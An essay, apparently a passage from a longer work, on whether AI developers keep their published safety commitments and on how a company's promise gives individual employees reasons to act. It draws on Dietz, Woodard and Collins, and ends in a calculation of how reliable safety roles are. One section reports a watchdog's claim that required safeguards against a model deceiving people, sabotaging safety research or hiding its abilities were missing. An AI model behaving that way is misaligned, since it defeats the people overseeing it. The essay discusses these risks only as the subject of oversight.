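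Karnofsky is right that nobody should have expected the details to stay the same. But Anthropic distinguished the details from the central pledge. In its note on the October 2024 changes, it said that it was making the policy more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader could reasonably expect the tests to change and the pledge to stay. Zvi therefore has the stronger argument, at least on behalf of people who relied on the pledge. Anthropic may have been justified in dropping the pledge, but it would still owe those people more than notice that the policy had changed.

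An earlier dispute is easier to settle. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic had dropped the commitment in March 2025, because dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped into levels. If the commitment was part of a revisable policy, Anthropic didn't breach it, because it revised the policy before the release. But it gave poor notice of the change, since the main version history on its website did not flag that the commitment had gone, and readers had to find this in a marked-up copy of the policy.

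Anthropic has also admitted to plain breaches. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months in the next version of the policy, but the tests were still late under the version in force at the time.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and links them to safeguards. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical abilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

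OpenAI allowed for competitors' actions in its safety commitments ten months before Anthropic did. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. An OpenAI employee therefore can't tell what the framework requires from her own company's model alone. She also needs to know what rivals have released and whether OpenAI has decided to respond.

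*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the second version, also notes that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The reviewer therefore concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a little harsh, since a promise to have safeguards still rules out having none, though a company could keep that promise with rather bad safeguards.

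In the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), Google DeepMind describes a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks". On its website, the company says the same protocols "ensure our most advanced AI models remain reliable". If we took "ensure" as a promise, one unreliable model would break it, whereas "aims" commits the company only to a serious attempt. The framework is the better guide, because that is where the company sets out what it will do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, calls the new section on governance "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, so the company largely decides for itself whether it has done what it said it would.

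### Seoul and the White House

A company may have made the same commitment elsewhere. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The commitments were voluntary, but they contained no exception for a company whose competitors went ahead with such a model.

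Anthropic could not cancel its part in the Seoul commitments by rewriting its own policy. It might say that it still complies, because each company sets its own thresholds and may decide that a risk is tolerable when other companies would impose it anyway. That might fit the wording of the commitments, but it is hard to believe that the governments in Seoul understood "intolerable" this way.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the more recent White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding", which a signed promise can be. A president could perhaps release the companies from their promise if they made it to the government, but if they made it to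 the public, he could only choose not to object if they broke it.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state hold an AI company to the current version of its own safety framework. The law applies mainly to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it doesn't, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The company may still change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

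The $1 million penalty is small, about 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company that only just counts as large. The law's ban on misleading statements about compliance may matter more, because it makes pretending to comply risky.

The document that the law enforces may not be the one that contains a company's main commitments. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also uses separate documents for SB 53. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding provisions on models used internally. If he is right, Anthropic could break a promise in its main policy without breaking the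 framework it offers for California to enforce. However, a court might not accept such a clear separation between the two documents.

Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the main duties come from the Act itself. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice sets out one way for them to show that they comply, and companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write and follow a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has the Act's duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to California's law.

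| Law | Who has the duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The large frontier developer | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against these providers since August 2026 | The provider of the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The large developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

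All of these duties fall on the company. If a release manager allows a release that breaches the framework, California can seek a penalty from his employer under SB 53, but not from him. The statute's provisions on individual employees mainly protect those who report dangers.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that it was OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but said it was taking a precautionary approach.

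Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported the allegation, which came from a group called the Midas Project. Its argument has four steps:

1. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as such a model.
3. OpenAI released it, apparently without those safeguards.
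4. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its framework, so OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI had released the model with some safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and sending high-risk traffic to a less capable model. But these safeguards mostly protect against people who misuse the model, while the Midas Project was complaining about the lack of protection against the model itself.

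OpenAI rejected the first step. It said that the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for a long time, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Fortune reported that OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

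The timing is awkward for OpenAI because readers outside the company could not have learned of the clarification before the release it excused. If the condition about autonomy was not already in the framework, OpenAI in effect revised its policy on the day the old version would have hindered the release. The earlier review of the framework slightly supports the Midas Project's position, because the reviewer took cybersecurity to be the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. But cybersecurity could be the only such category and still trigger those safeguards only when a further condition is met.

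A court might well side with OpenAI anyway. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but they are more reluctant to punish someone under an unclear rule. No ruling on the allegation is known.

Winning in court would not show that OpenAI had kept its word. William Paley, in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), tells of a commander who promised a garrison that no blood would be shed if it surrendered. It surrendered, and he buried the soldiers alive. Paley concluded that a promisor must keep a promise in the sense in which he believed, at the time, that the other person understood it. By that test, OpenAI is bound by the meaning it expected readers to take from the sentence when it published the framework in 2025, even if it privately had the narrower reading in mind. A company that later calls its own wording ambiguous had good reason to ask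 how readers would understand it.

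## Testing whether the company's reason is also a reason for each employee

The evaluator may conclude that her company ought to keep its promise about test T and still wonder whether this gives her a reason to act. The reason belongs to the company, and a group can have features that its members lack. A choir, for example, can be loud even though each singer is quiet. Philosophers have proposed four principles for deriving a member's reason from a group's, which differ mainly in what they imply for members whose colleagues won't cooperate.

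### The Simple Principle

The most natural proposal is what Dietz calls the *Simple Principle*: if we together ought to do something, each of us ought to do her part in it, and if we together ought not to do it, each of us ought not to do her part.

Dietz rejects this principle, partly because a member's part can be pointless on its own. Suppose you and I ought to paint a house together, and my job is to mix the paints. You abandon the project, and I can't paint the house alone. By the Simple Principle, I ought to mix the paints anyway, though nobody will use them. An evaluator's work would be similarly pointless if she spent a week preparing files for an outside body that nobody was going to invite.

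Doing your part alone can also be disastrous, as it would be for an industrialist who released her chemical while the other kept his. In another version of Gibbard's case, Dietz supposes that a million lives are in danger:

| | You do A | You do B |
|---|---|---|
| **I do A** | 100 saved | All die |
| **I do B** | All die | All saved |

Together we ought to do B. But if you are going to do A, I can save a hundred people by doing A as well, and nobody by doing B. The Simple Principle still implies that I ought to do B, which can't be right.

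### Woodard's weaker principle

Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, defends the view that I keep a reason to do my part when the others refuse, though my other reasons can outweigh it. He rejects what he calls the *willingness requirement*, the condition that I have a group-based reason only if enough others are willing to cooperate.

Woodard uses Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who comes across Pedro about to shoot twenty captives. Pedro offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill all twenty. Many people feel that Jim has a reason to refuse even if he ought to accept. Woodard explains this feeling by looking at what the two men could do together. The best thing would be for neither to shoot anyone, and Jim's part in that is not to shoot. Jim still has this reason even though Pedro won't do his part, but it is much weaker than his reason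 to save nineteen lives, so Woodard thinks Jim should accept.

Dietz replies that we don't need a group to explain Jim's reluctance, because plausibly everyone always has some reason not to kill. Mixing paint is a better test, since nobody has a standing reason to do that. Once you have left, I seem to have no reason at all to mix the paints.

His other objection is about the strength of the reason. Suppose that being able to save *n* lives gives a person or a group a reason of strength *n*. In the case above, you and I have a reason of strength 1,000,000 to do B together. Suppose also that if you won't cooperate, I still have a reason to do my part, but it is only one thousandth as strong.

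- My reason to do B: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000
- My reason to do A: 100

So I ought to do B, and a hundred people die for nothing. The fraction would have to be smaller than one ten-thousandth to avoid this result in this case. Even then, the problem would return in a case with more lives at stake, so no fixed fraction is small enough.

Dietz notes that Woodard never claimed that the strength of a member's reason is proportional to the strength of the group's. Woodard could put a ceiling on the strength of a member's reason, but any ceiling would be arbitrary. He could also say that a member has no reason to do their part if a hundred people would die as a result. But he thinks that Jim has a reason to refuse even though nineteen more people would die, and it is hard to see why the reason would survive nineteen deaths but not a hundred.

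### Powers or willingness?

Woodard (2017), in *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons*, answers the charge of recklessness by pointing out that we also have *act-based* reasons, which depend on our own acts rather than on a pattern of action that includes them. Driving on the other side of the road might be my part in some excellent reform, but if nobody else is switching, I have a very strong act-based reason not to do it. So we can say that my group-based reason remains but is outweighed.

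This shows that there is always a reason against a reckless act, but not that it is always the stronger reason. In the case with a million lives, my act-based reason to do A has a strength of only 100. Woodard sensibly says that group-based reasons are usually relatively weak when the others are unwilling, but he doesn't say what makes them weak enough, so Dietz's arithmetic is still a problem for him.

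Woodard's positive argument is that a group-based reason depends on what the members have the power to do, whether or not they are willing to do it. I have no reason to cure cancer by clicking my fingers, because I can't. But if I'm deciding whether to volunteer for six months, I don't rule it out because I predict that I will sometimes lack the motivation. I ask what I could do if I chose. Woodard thinks we should treat a group's options in the same way and count every pattern of action in which each member could play her part. He admits that the two cases differ, since a prediction about me may depend on what I am now deciding, while a prediction about you often doesn't. He thinks this difference doesn't matter, but it seems important to me, because I can set aside a prediction about myself when the decision is mine, whereas Jim can't set aside a prediction about Pedro in this way, since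 he can't decide for him.

To test the principle, we need a case in which doing your part alone has no drawbacks and achieves nothing. Woodard imagines that Paddy and Compo could each cut their carbon emissions by 100 g, but the environment benefits only if they cut 200 g between them. If Paddy cuts his by 100 g, Compo raises his by the same amount. Woodard thinks Paddy may still have a reason to make the cut, because it is his part in something good that they could do together. For readers who don't share this intuition, he gives a second example. You are about to buy a lampshade when you find out that it is made of human skin, and another customer is ready to buy it if you don't. Surely you have a reason not to buy it, even though your refusal will achieve nothing.

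The lampshade example is much more convincing than the carbon example, but that is probably because we would be disgusted to own such a lampshade whatever anyone else did. Woodard himself worries that this disgust may distract us. His principle also has odd results. He accepts that if two neighbours could come and mend his fence, he has a weak reason to open the door and stand aside for them, even though they have no intention of coming.

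Woodard seems to have changed his mind since. His book *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously* (2019) has a section called "Accepting the Willingness Requirement", and he writes in the preface that Dietz's comments strongly influenced the book's claims.

### When the others will do their parts

In 1987, the philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a more cautious principle, that if a group act is right and the group performs it, each member's contribution is right too. Dietz restates this as a principle about what to do: if we together ought to do something, and we will do it if I do my part, then I ought to do my part. Under this principle, I no longer have to mix paint for a house that nobody will paint, or do B when you are doing A.

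Jackson's principle is too strong because it leaves no room for a member to have a stronger reason that the group doesn't share, such as a reason to rescue her own child. Dietz therefore keeps the condition about the other members and weakens the conclusion. If some fact about our doing something is a reason for us to do it, and we will do it if I do my part, then I have *a reason* to do my part. In the same way, if the fact is a reason for us not to do it, I have a reason not to do my part.

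| Principle | If the others will do their parts | If they won't |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple Principle** | She ought to do hers | She ought to do hers |
| **Woodard** | She has some reason to do hers | She may still have some reason to do hers |
| **Jackson** | She ought to do hers | Nothing follows |
| **Dietz** | She has some reason to do hers | She has no group-based reason to do hers |

Dietz leaves the strength of this reason open. Each member's reason might be as strong as the group's, or only a share of it. If a company of 1,000 people had a reason of strength 1,000,000, each employee could have a reason of strength 1,000,000 on the first view and 1,000 on the second. This difference could determine whether the reason outweighs an employee's other plans.

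He also leaves open whether the others must *intend* to act with me, or whether it is enough that they happen to do the right things. Woodard has a good example for the second answer. Paddy and Eddy will get the best result if both choose "High", and Eddy is trying to cooperate. If Eddy were replaced by a man who wants to ruin the result but reasons so badly that he reliably chooses "High" too, it is hard to believe that Paddy would lose any group-based reason he had to choose "High". Similarly, an evaluator who knows that the release manager will hold the model back needn't ask whether the manager cares about safety or just wants less work that month.

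In his later article, Dietz mentions another way a member's reason might lapse. The original principle dealt only with contributions that would be useless because too few others will join in, but a contribution may also be unnecessary because enough others already will. If two reviewers have already done all the checking a safeguard needs, it is still true that the company will have the safeguard checked if a third reviewer joins in, but she may have more reason to do something else.

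### Counting the same reason twice

Dietz noticed that his principle could make a joint act look better than it is. Two people are in danger. I can either help you save one or save the other on my own, but there isn't time for both. If I help you, my act saves a life, which is a reason for me to help. *Our* act also saves a life, so by the principle I have a group-based reason to help as well. Adding these reasons together would give me more reason to join you than to act alone, even though one person is saved either way.

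He therefore adds a rule against double-counting. When my personal reason and my group-based reason come from the same feature of the outcome, I can appeal to either to justify what I do, but having both doesn't make the justification stronger.

This small correction has a large consequence. Dietz argues that a group's general reasons to do good never make a difference to what a member ought to do, as long as the others are agreeable. Take any good result of what we do together:

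1. If the result depends on my part, I already have a reason of my own to bring it about. The group-based reason derives from the same result, so it adds nothing.
2. If the result will come about whatever I do, I have a new reason to join in. But I have an equally strong reason to do my part in every other plan that has the same result, including one in which you carry out the rescue and I go to the beach. These reasons cancel out.

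The second step explains why the others must be agreeable. You have to be willing to treat my trip to the beach as my part in our plan. Your willingness wouldn't change what you do, only whether we count as acting together.

Strangers on a riverbank could easily agree that one of them will go to the beach, but employees often couldn't make such an agreement. If the company's rules require three reviewers, the third can't arrange with the other two that her part will be to go to the beach. She might then still have a group-based reason to do an unnecessary review, because the reasons for the alternatives no longer cancel it. But if group-based reasons don't depend on whether the group acts intentionally, her colleagues' agreement doesn't matter and the reasons do cancel.

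In most cases, a company's mission does not give its staff extra reasons to be careful. For example, a release manager who could prevent deaths by holding a model back already has a very strong reason to do so, and the company's reason to prevent those same deaths does not change what he should do.

### What a promise adds

The rule against double-counting doesn't apply to some of a group's reasons. Dietz calls a reason *act-relative* if we can state it only by referring to the act itself, and *agent-relative* if only by referring to the agent itself. "Someone's life is saved" can be true of both my act and our act. But if we tell a lie together, no act of mine is the group's lie, because I am not the group and my acts are not its acts. So the group's reason not to tell it can't be one I already had.

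His example of an act-relative reason is a reason to do something because it would fulfil a promise. He doesn't apply this to companies, but we can say that our company has a reason to hold its model back because doing so would keep its promise. The release manager made no promise, so nothing he does by himself would keep one. But if the company will keep its promise as long as he holds the model back, he gains a reason to hold it back that is separate from his own concern for safety.

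The difference is easiest to see when there is no danger. If T turns out to be a poor test and everyone at the company is rightly sure that the model is harmless, the manager still has a reason to wait for an outside check that the manager of an equally harmless model would lack at a company that had made no promise. That reason may not be strong, but if it is stronger than his reasons to go ahead, the promise changes what he ought to do.

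This argument assumes that groups have reasons to keep their promises, which Dietz doesn't try to show. It also assumes that promises matter for more than their effects. If the company breaks its word, it lets down the people who relied on it, and the manager already has his own reason not to let them down. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong only because it disappoints people and damages trust should therefore conclude that the company's promise gives the manager no extra reason. Readers who feel some obligation to keep a promise even to someone who will never find out whether they kept it will be more inclined to accept the extra reason.

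Dietz's principle also covers reasons *not* to do one's part, and these can apply even when the harm will happen anyway. In the shooting case, suppose you and I agree to shoot and you are going to do it. If I shoot too, we will kill the victim together, so I have a group-based reason not to shoot, although the victim will die either way. Likewise, our manager has a reason not to sign off on the release even if a second manager is about to approve it. The fact that others will go ahead without him may excuse him from helping with a plan that is bound to fail, but it doesn't follow that he may help with the breach.

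### Jedenheim Edling's counterexample

Shooting cases also make trouble for the principle. Jedenheim Edling (2019), in *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons*, uses a similar pair of shooters, who have these options:

| | You shoot | You don't shoot |
|---|---|---|
| **I shoot** | The victim dies | The victim dies |
| **I don't shoot** | The victim dies | The victim lives |

You are going to shoot. If I don't, we will have performed the combination "I don't shoot, you shoot", and the victim will die. We have a reason against that combination, because the victim would have lived if neither of us had shot. Since we will perform it if I do my part, which is not shooting, Dietz's principle implies that I have a reason against *not shooting*. This seems plainly false, because my not shooting contributes nothing to the death and the best outcome requires it.

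Dietz could reply that the mistake is harmless, because I also have a reason against shooting and it cancels out the reason to shoot. Jedenheim Edling answers that I still shouldn't have the reason to shoot. He also thinks that requiring an agreement between us wouldn't help, because I would contribute nothing to the death even if we had agreed that only you would shoot. Dietz might also say that members inherit only reasons for acts and never reasons against them, but it would be odd if they inherited one kind and not the other.

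Jedenheim Edling then tries a repair, the *Revised Principle*. It covers only the group acts that I can bring about, given what the others will actually do. I have a reason to do my part in one of these acts if its outcome is better than that of any other, and a reason against doing my part if its outcome is worse. This solves the shooting problem, because you will shoot and the victim will die whatever I do, so neither of the acts I can bring about is worse than the other.

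But the repair fails in the case with a million lives. If you do A, the better of the two acts I can bring about is our both doing A, which saves a hundred people. So on the Revised Principle I have a group-based reason to do A. But I can't have inherited it from the group, because the only thing we together have a reason to do is B. Jedenheim Edling concludes that the repair lets members inherit reasons that the group never had.

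Dietz concedes that you and I may have a reason to both do A *rather than* let everyone die. He sets this aside because he is asking what we have reason to do, not what we have reason to do rather than some alternative. Someone who thinks that reasons always favour one option over another would find the Revised Principle much more attractive. Dietz leaves open whether any group reasons work this way.

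Dietz does not appear to have published a reply. The objection is sound against the principle as he worded it, but a narrower version may avoid it. A member would inherit a reason against her part only if that part *contributes* to what is wrong with the group act. When we both shoot, each bullet contributes to the death, so I would keep my reason not to shoot. Not shooting doesn't contribute, so I would have no reason against it. Dietz would then have to explain what counts as contributing, which is difficult when several people each do enough to produce the same harm.

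Jedenheim Edling discusses only reasons to make outcomes better, but inside a company the problem would also arise for promises. Suppose that either of two managers can release the model without the other, and the second is going to do it. If the first refuses, the company still breaks its promise, so on Dietz's wording the first manager would have a reason against refusing. There is a better answer here than in the case of the two shooters, because a company has rules that settle which acts make up a release. Refusing to sign isn't one of them, so a manager who refuses has no part in what the company then does.

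### What organisation changes

Dietz's decision to leave corporations aside affects more than the example of the two managers. In his cases, what the other person will do is a fixed fact I have to work around. In a company, what other people will do depends on orders and deadlines, which some employees control. Dietz's principle also doesn't help with Schulz's problem of who gets which part, because everyone's part is obvious in Dietz's examples.

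An organisation may also give its staff reasons that don't derive from its own. Woodard mentions reasons of authority, which depend on what a group agent can decide. If the company orders its release manager to wait, the order may give him a reason to wait even if the company had no good reason to issue it. The four principles don't cover such reasons, because each starts from what the group ought to do or has reason to do.

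Of the four, Dietz's is the best for the staff, if we read "part" as something that contributes to the company's act. It gives the payments engineer no reason, and we can't give her a part by describing the company's plan as "hold the model back and keep the payments running". Woodard also rules out adding unrelated activities in this way. If you and I could mend a fence, then you, I and Donald Trump could also mend it while he did something unrelated, but that gives nobody a new reason.

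The evaluator has a group-based reason to run T properly if the company will act on the result, but not if the board has already decided to release the model whatever the score. Even then, she shouldn't invent a score, because she herself would be lying. An honest score might also change the board's mind, which would give her a reason to try to get the group to act. So the board's decision could at most excuse her from extra work whose only use is to keep the company's promise.

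The release manager needs less cooperation than she does. The company promised not to do something, so if nobody else releases the model, he can keep the promise by waiting. The chief executive's part, by contrast, is mostly to make other people's parts possible. If they would start preparing for a delay as soon as he ordered one, the fact that nobody is preparing yet doesn't mean he has no reason to order it.

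Promises to do something are harder to keep than promises to refrain from something. Suppose the company has promised to publish a report on its model's dangers, and two employees must each write half. Each is correctly certain that the other won't finish. On Dietz's view, neither has a group-based reason to write her half, so the company breaks its promise even though both did everything the principle required. They may still have had good reason to speak to each other or to their boss.

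### Pausing alone

We can ask the same questions one level up, with the AI developers as the group and a single company as the member. Suppose that the developers together ought to pause work on some dangerous kind of model, but only one of them is willing. It might argue like this:

1. A company has a reason to do its part in a joint pause only if the other developers will do theirs.
2. The other developers won't.
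3. So the company has no reason to pause.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they rule out only a reason that the company would inherit from the industry. The company may have other reasons to pause, for instance that its own model would hurt people, or that it promised to. The promise about test T doesn't mention competitors, and the company's reason to keep it doesn't derive from anyone else's reason. A company that wants its rivals' behaviour to matter has to write that into the promise, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done.

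The first premise applies Dietz's principle to helping with something good, but the principle also gives members a reason not to help with something bad. If the developers would together do serious harm by going ahead, each might have a reason to stay out even though the others will carry on, like the person who refuses to fire a second bullet. But the two people in that case had agreed to shoot, whereas rival companies haven't agreed to do harm, and it isn't clear that their separate actions count as something they do together.

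Woodard's early position was that the first premise is false. He discusses another of Williams's characters, George, a newly qualified chemist with a young family. George's only job offer is in chemical weapons research, which he abhors. If he turns it down, someone equally competent will do the work with equal vigour. Woodard thinks George ought to refuse, because refusing is his part in a general moratorium on such research, even though there won't be one. Unilateral disarmament, he says, likewise gets part of its value from universal disarmament, even though that isn't going to happen.

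Yet Woodard also thinks that Jim should accept Pedro's offer. George's refusal harms only George and his family, whereas Jim's would lead to nineteen more deaths. If a company would lose only customers and prestige by pausing alone, it is like George, and the fact that a competitor will take its place doesn't settle whether it should pause. If a careless competitor would take its place and do much more damage, the company is like Jim, and even on Woodard's view it should probably carry on. Anthropic made the second kind of argument for changing its policy in February 2026.

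People often confuse these two arguments. "Pausing alone is pointless" means that it would make no difference, and "pausing alone is dangerous" means that it would make things worse. They can't both be true of the same pause, and each needs evidence. A pause would be strictly pointless only if it influenced no one and competitors made up for it as exactly as Compo makes up for Paddy's carbon, without even a few months' delay. Woodard notes that voting for a party that is sure to lose can still encourage others to vote for it next time, and a company that stopped work at great expense might be at least as persuasive.

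He once considered a compromise under which a member has no group-based reason to do their part if the others are *reasonably* unwilling to do theirs. This would work badly among developers. If each may reasonably refuse to pause because the rest refuse, all of them are excused, and the industry keeps doing what it ought to stop.

Dietz's own suggestion, *team reasoning*, is more useful. Each person asks what *we* should do, as Blomberg and Petersson proposed for the two rescuers at the burning building. *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (Dietz 2019) applies this to another case like Gibbard's, in which two donors can each give to a charity that lifts one person out of poverty, or to a campaign that will lift millions out of poverty if both support it and achieve nothing if only one does. Dietz recommends team reasoning so that they don't both settle for the charity. A team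 reasoner can be "circumspect", meaning that she considers whether she expects the others to do their parts.

Dietz also borrows an argument from Donald Regan to show that doing the most good together never requires anyone to do less good individually. If one member could have produced a better outcome by acting differently, the group could have produced it too, so the original outcome wasn't the group's best. So if a joint pause is the best thing the developers can do, no company would do more good by dropping out.

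A company might make more money by dropping out of an agreed pause. If each company profits from carrying on whether or not the others pause, but all of them would be better off if they all paused, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dietz's principle gives a company in this position a group-based reason to keep to the pause once the others are keeping to it. This reason comes from the benefit to all of them, so it adds to the company's concern for the others and might outweigh the lost profit.

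A cautious company could therefore offer to pause if enough of the others do too, with some way to verify that they have. If they refuse, the company doesn't have to pause, so it avoids a pause that would be pointless or dangerous. A company that objects only to pausing *alone* has given no reason not to make this offer.

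## Turning a commitment into roles and procedures

According to Dietz's principle, an employee's reason to do her part depends on whether her colleagues will do theirs. Strangers may have to guess whether others will do their part, but a company can organise its staff so that they do. It can decide what has to happen, divide the work into roles, and coordinate the people who perform them. If it does this well, the evaluator knows that somebody will act on her score.

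### Sufficient roles

Collins notes that when a group decides to act, its procedure usually gives members roles that will together get it done. She calls a set of roles *sufficient* for a result if the result would come about in a high proportion of likely futures, provided enough members used their roles with the aim of producing it. No set of roles can guarantee the result, because events beyond the group's control may prevent it. The more important the duty, the higher the proportion must be. A company can tolerate more lapses in its promise to send out a newsletter than in its promise to hold back a dangerous model.

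The promise about test T needs at least four roles:

- The evaluator runs T and records the true score.
- Someone takes the score to whoever decides on releases.
- Someone finds the outside body, pays it and gives it access to safeguard S.
- The release manager holds the model until the check is complete.

If the company fails to assign one of these four roles, it may break its promise even if the people in the other three do their jobs perfectly. For example, an honest score doesn't help if nobody reads it.

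Suppose the company published its promise without making it anyone's job to find the outside body. Every employee could then truthfully say that she had done her job. Collins discusses a similar hypothetical case, in which Médecins Sans Frontières has a duty to operate in Syria but no procedures for working there during the war. In her view, the organisation still has a duty, because the original one "transmutes" into a duty to create the missing roles, and its members should use the roles they do have to get this onto the agenda.

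The word "transmutes" is a little unfortunate, because it suggests that the original duty disappears. If the organisation took so long to create the roles that the war ended first, it would be at fault for never operating in Syria, as well as for organising slowly. It seems better to say that it has both the original duty and a duty to create the roles. Likewise, a company can't escape its promise by failing to create the roles needed to keep it.

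### Coordination as the group's own task

Collins argues that only the group can reliably produce this coordination. Her example is a team of lifeguards facing a complicated rescue, where one person has to fetch the boat, another has to direct it, and the timing has to be right. Each lifeguard may swim well and want to help. But without a plan for the whole team, none of them knows which role the others will take, so none of them knows which to take herself, and the rescue will almost surely fail. The team must therefore have settled the division of roles beforehand.

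Collins assumes that you can do something only if trying would be likely enough to succeed. By that standard, these people can perform the rescue as an organised team but not without the organisation. She compares this to running ten kilometres. A runner's legs and lungs can each move in the right way, but only the runner can get them to do it together.

The team can't make Sandra drag the boat to the water, because that is up to Sandra. But it can arrange for Sandy to do it if Sandra doesn't. The team then controls whether the boat reaches the water, but not who takes it there. Collins calls this *structural control*. The control is imperfect, since everyone might walk off the beach, but a person controls whether they lift a cup even though an earthquake could stop them.

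If this much control is enough for a duty, as Collins assumes, the team can have a duty to produce the coordination, while each lifeguard has a duty to play her part in it. The team's duty is then more than the sum of theirs. Collins adds that the group's duty explains why the members have their duties, and that it persists when staff change. When one lifeguard retires, her duties pass to her replacement, and the team still has its duty to keep swimmers safe.

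An individualist could object that Collins makes the wrong comparison. She shows that the team can do more than the same people could do without a procedure. But once they have one, some of them draw up the plan and the rest follow it, and if they all do that well, the rescue will probably succeed. So perhaps the team's duty is only the sum of these individual duties, whoever holds each post. This view fits retirements quite well. It fits less well when a necessary post doesn't exist, as in the Syrian example, because then no one has the duties that would go with it. The members may each have a duty to ask for the post, but even if they all ask, the work still has to be done.

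AI developers need this kind of coordination too, because a safety researcher can't tell another department to postpone its product. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of its safety goals will need coordination across many departments. In its main policy, it adds that this work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with its immediate commercial priorities, so it publishes the goals to put pressure on itself.

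### How reliable are four roles?

An invented calculation shows how much depends on the way a company arranges its roles. Suppose that each of the four people does the job properly on 95% of releases, and that their failures have nothing to do with one another. The company keeps its promise only if all four succeed:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

So even though all four people are reliable, the company breaks its promise on almost one release in five. Its chance of keeping the promise on ten releases in a row is about 13%.

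If each person has an equally reliable back-up who fails independently, a role goes unperformed only when both people fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Each role is therefore performed with a probability of 0.9975, and all four with a probability of 0.9975⁴ ≈ 0.99. The chance of ten successes in a row rises to about 90%.

But colleagues often skip a task for the same reason, such as a launch on Thursday. Suppose each person is still 95% reliable overall, but on 4% of releases a deadline makes everyone, including the back-ups, skip the job. On the other 96%, each person fails about 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. The company now succeeds about 92% of the time without back-ups (0.96 × 0.99⁴) and about 96% of the time with them.

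| Why people fail | Without back-ups | With back-ups | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated reasons | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Mostly a shared deadline | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Only a shared deadline | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

When there are no back-ups, the shared deadline improves the figure, because the same number of individual failures falls on fewer releases. But it removes most of the benefit of back-ups, and even a hundred for each role couldn't raise the figure above 0.96. The company needs somebody whom the deadline doesn't affect, perhaps an outside body paid the same fee no matter when it finishes. A real deadline may also be tightest for the company's most advanced model, when keeping the promise matters most.

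The release manager needs a different kind of back-up, because his job is to refrain from releasing the model. If a second manager can release it without him, the company keeps its promise only if both hold back, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. If a release needs both signatures, one refusal is enough to stop it, and the chance that the company keeps its promise rises to 0.9975.

Collins says that the people who set up a procedure may have failed in their own duty if they provided no back-ups, too few checks or too few staff, or gave too much of the work to too few people. So when an evaluator who is exhausted from doing three people's work makes a mistake, we should also ask who assigned her that work. Collins sensibly adds that it would be too demanding to expect a group's founders to prepare it for every possible change in circumstances.

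### Who does these jobs at the developers

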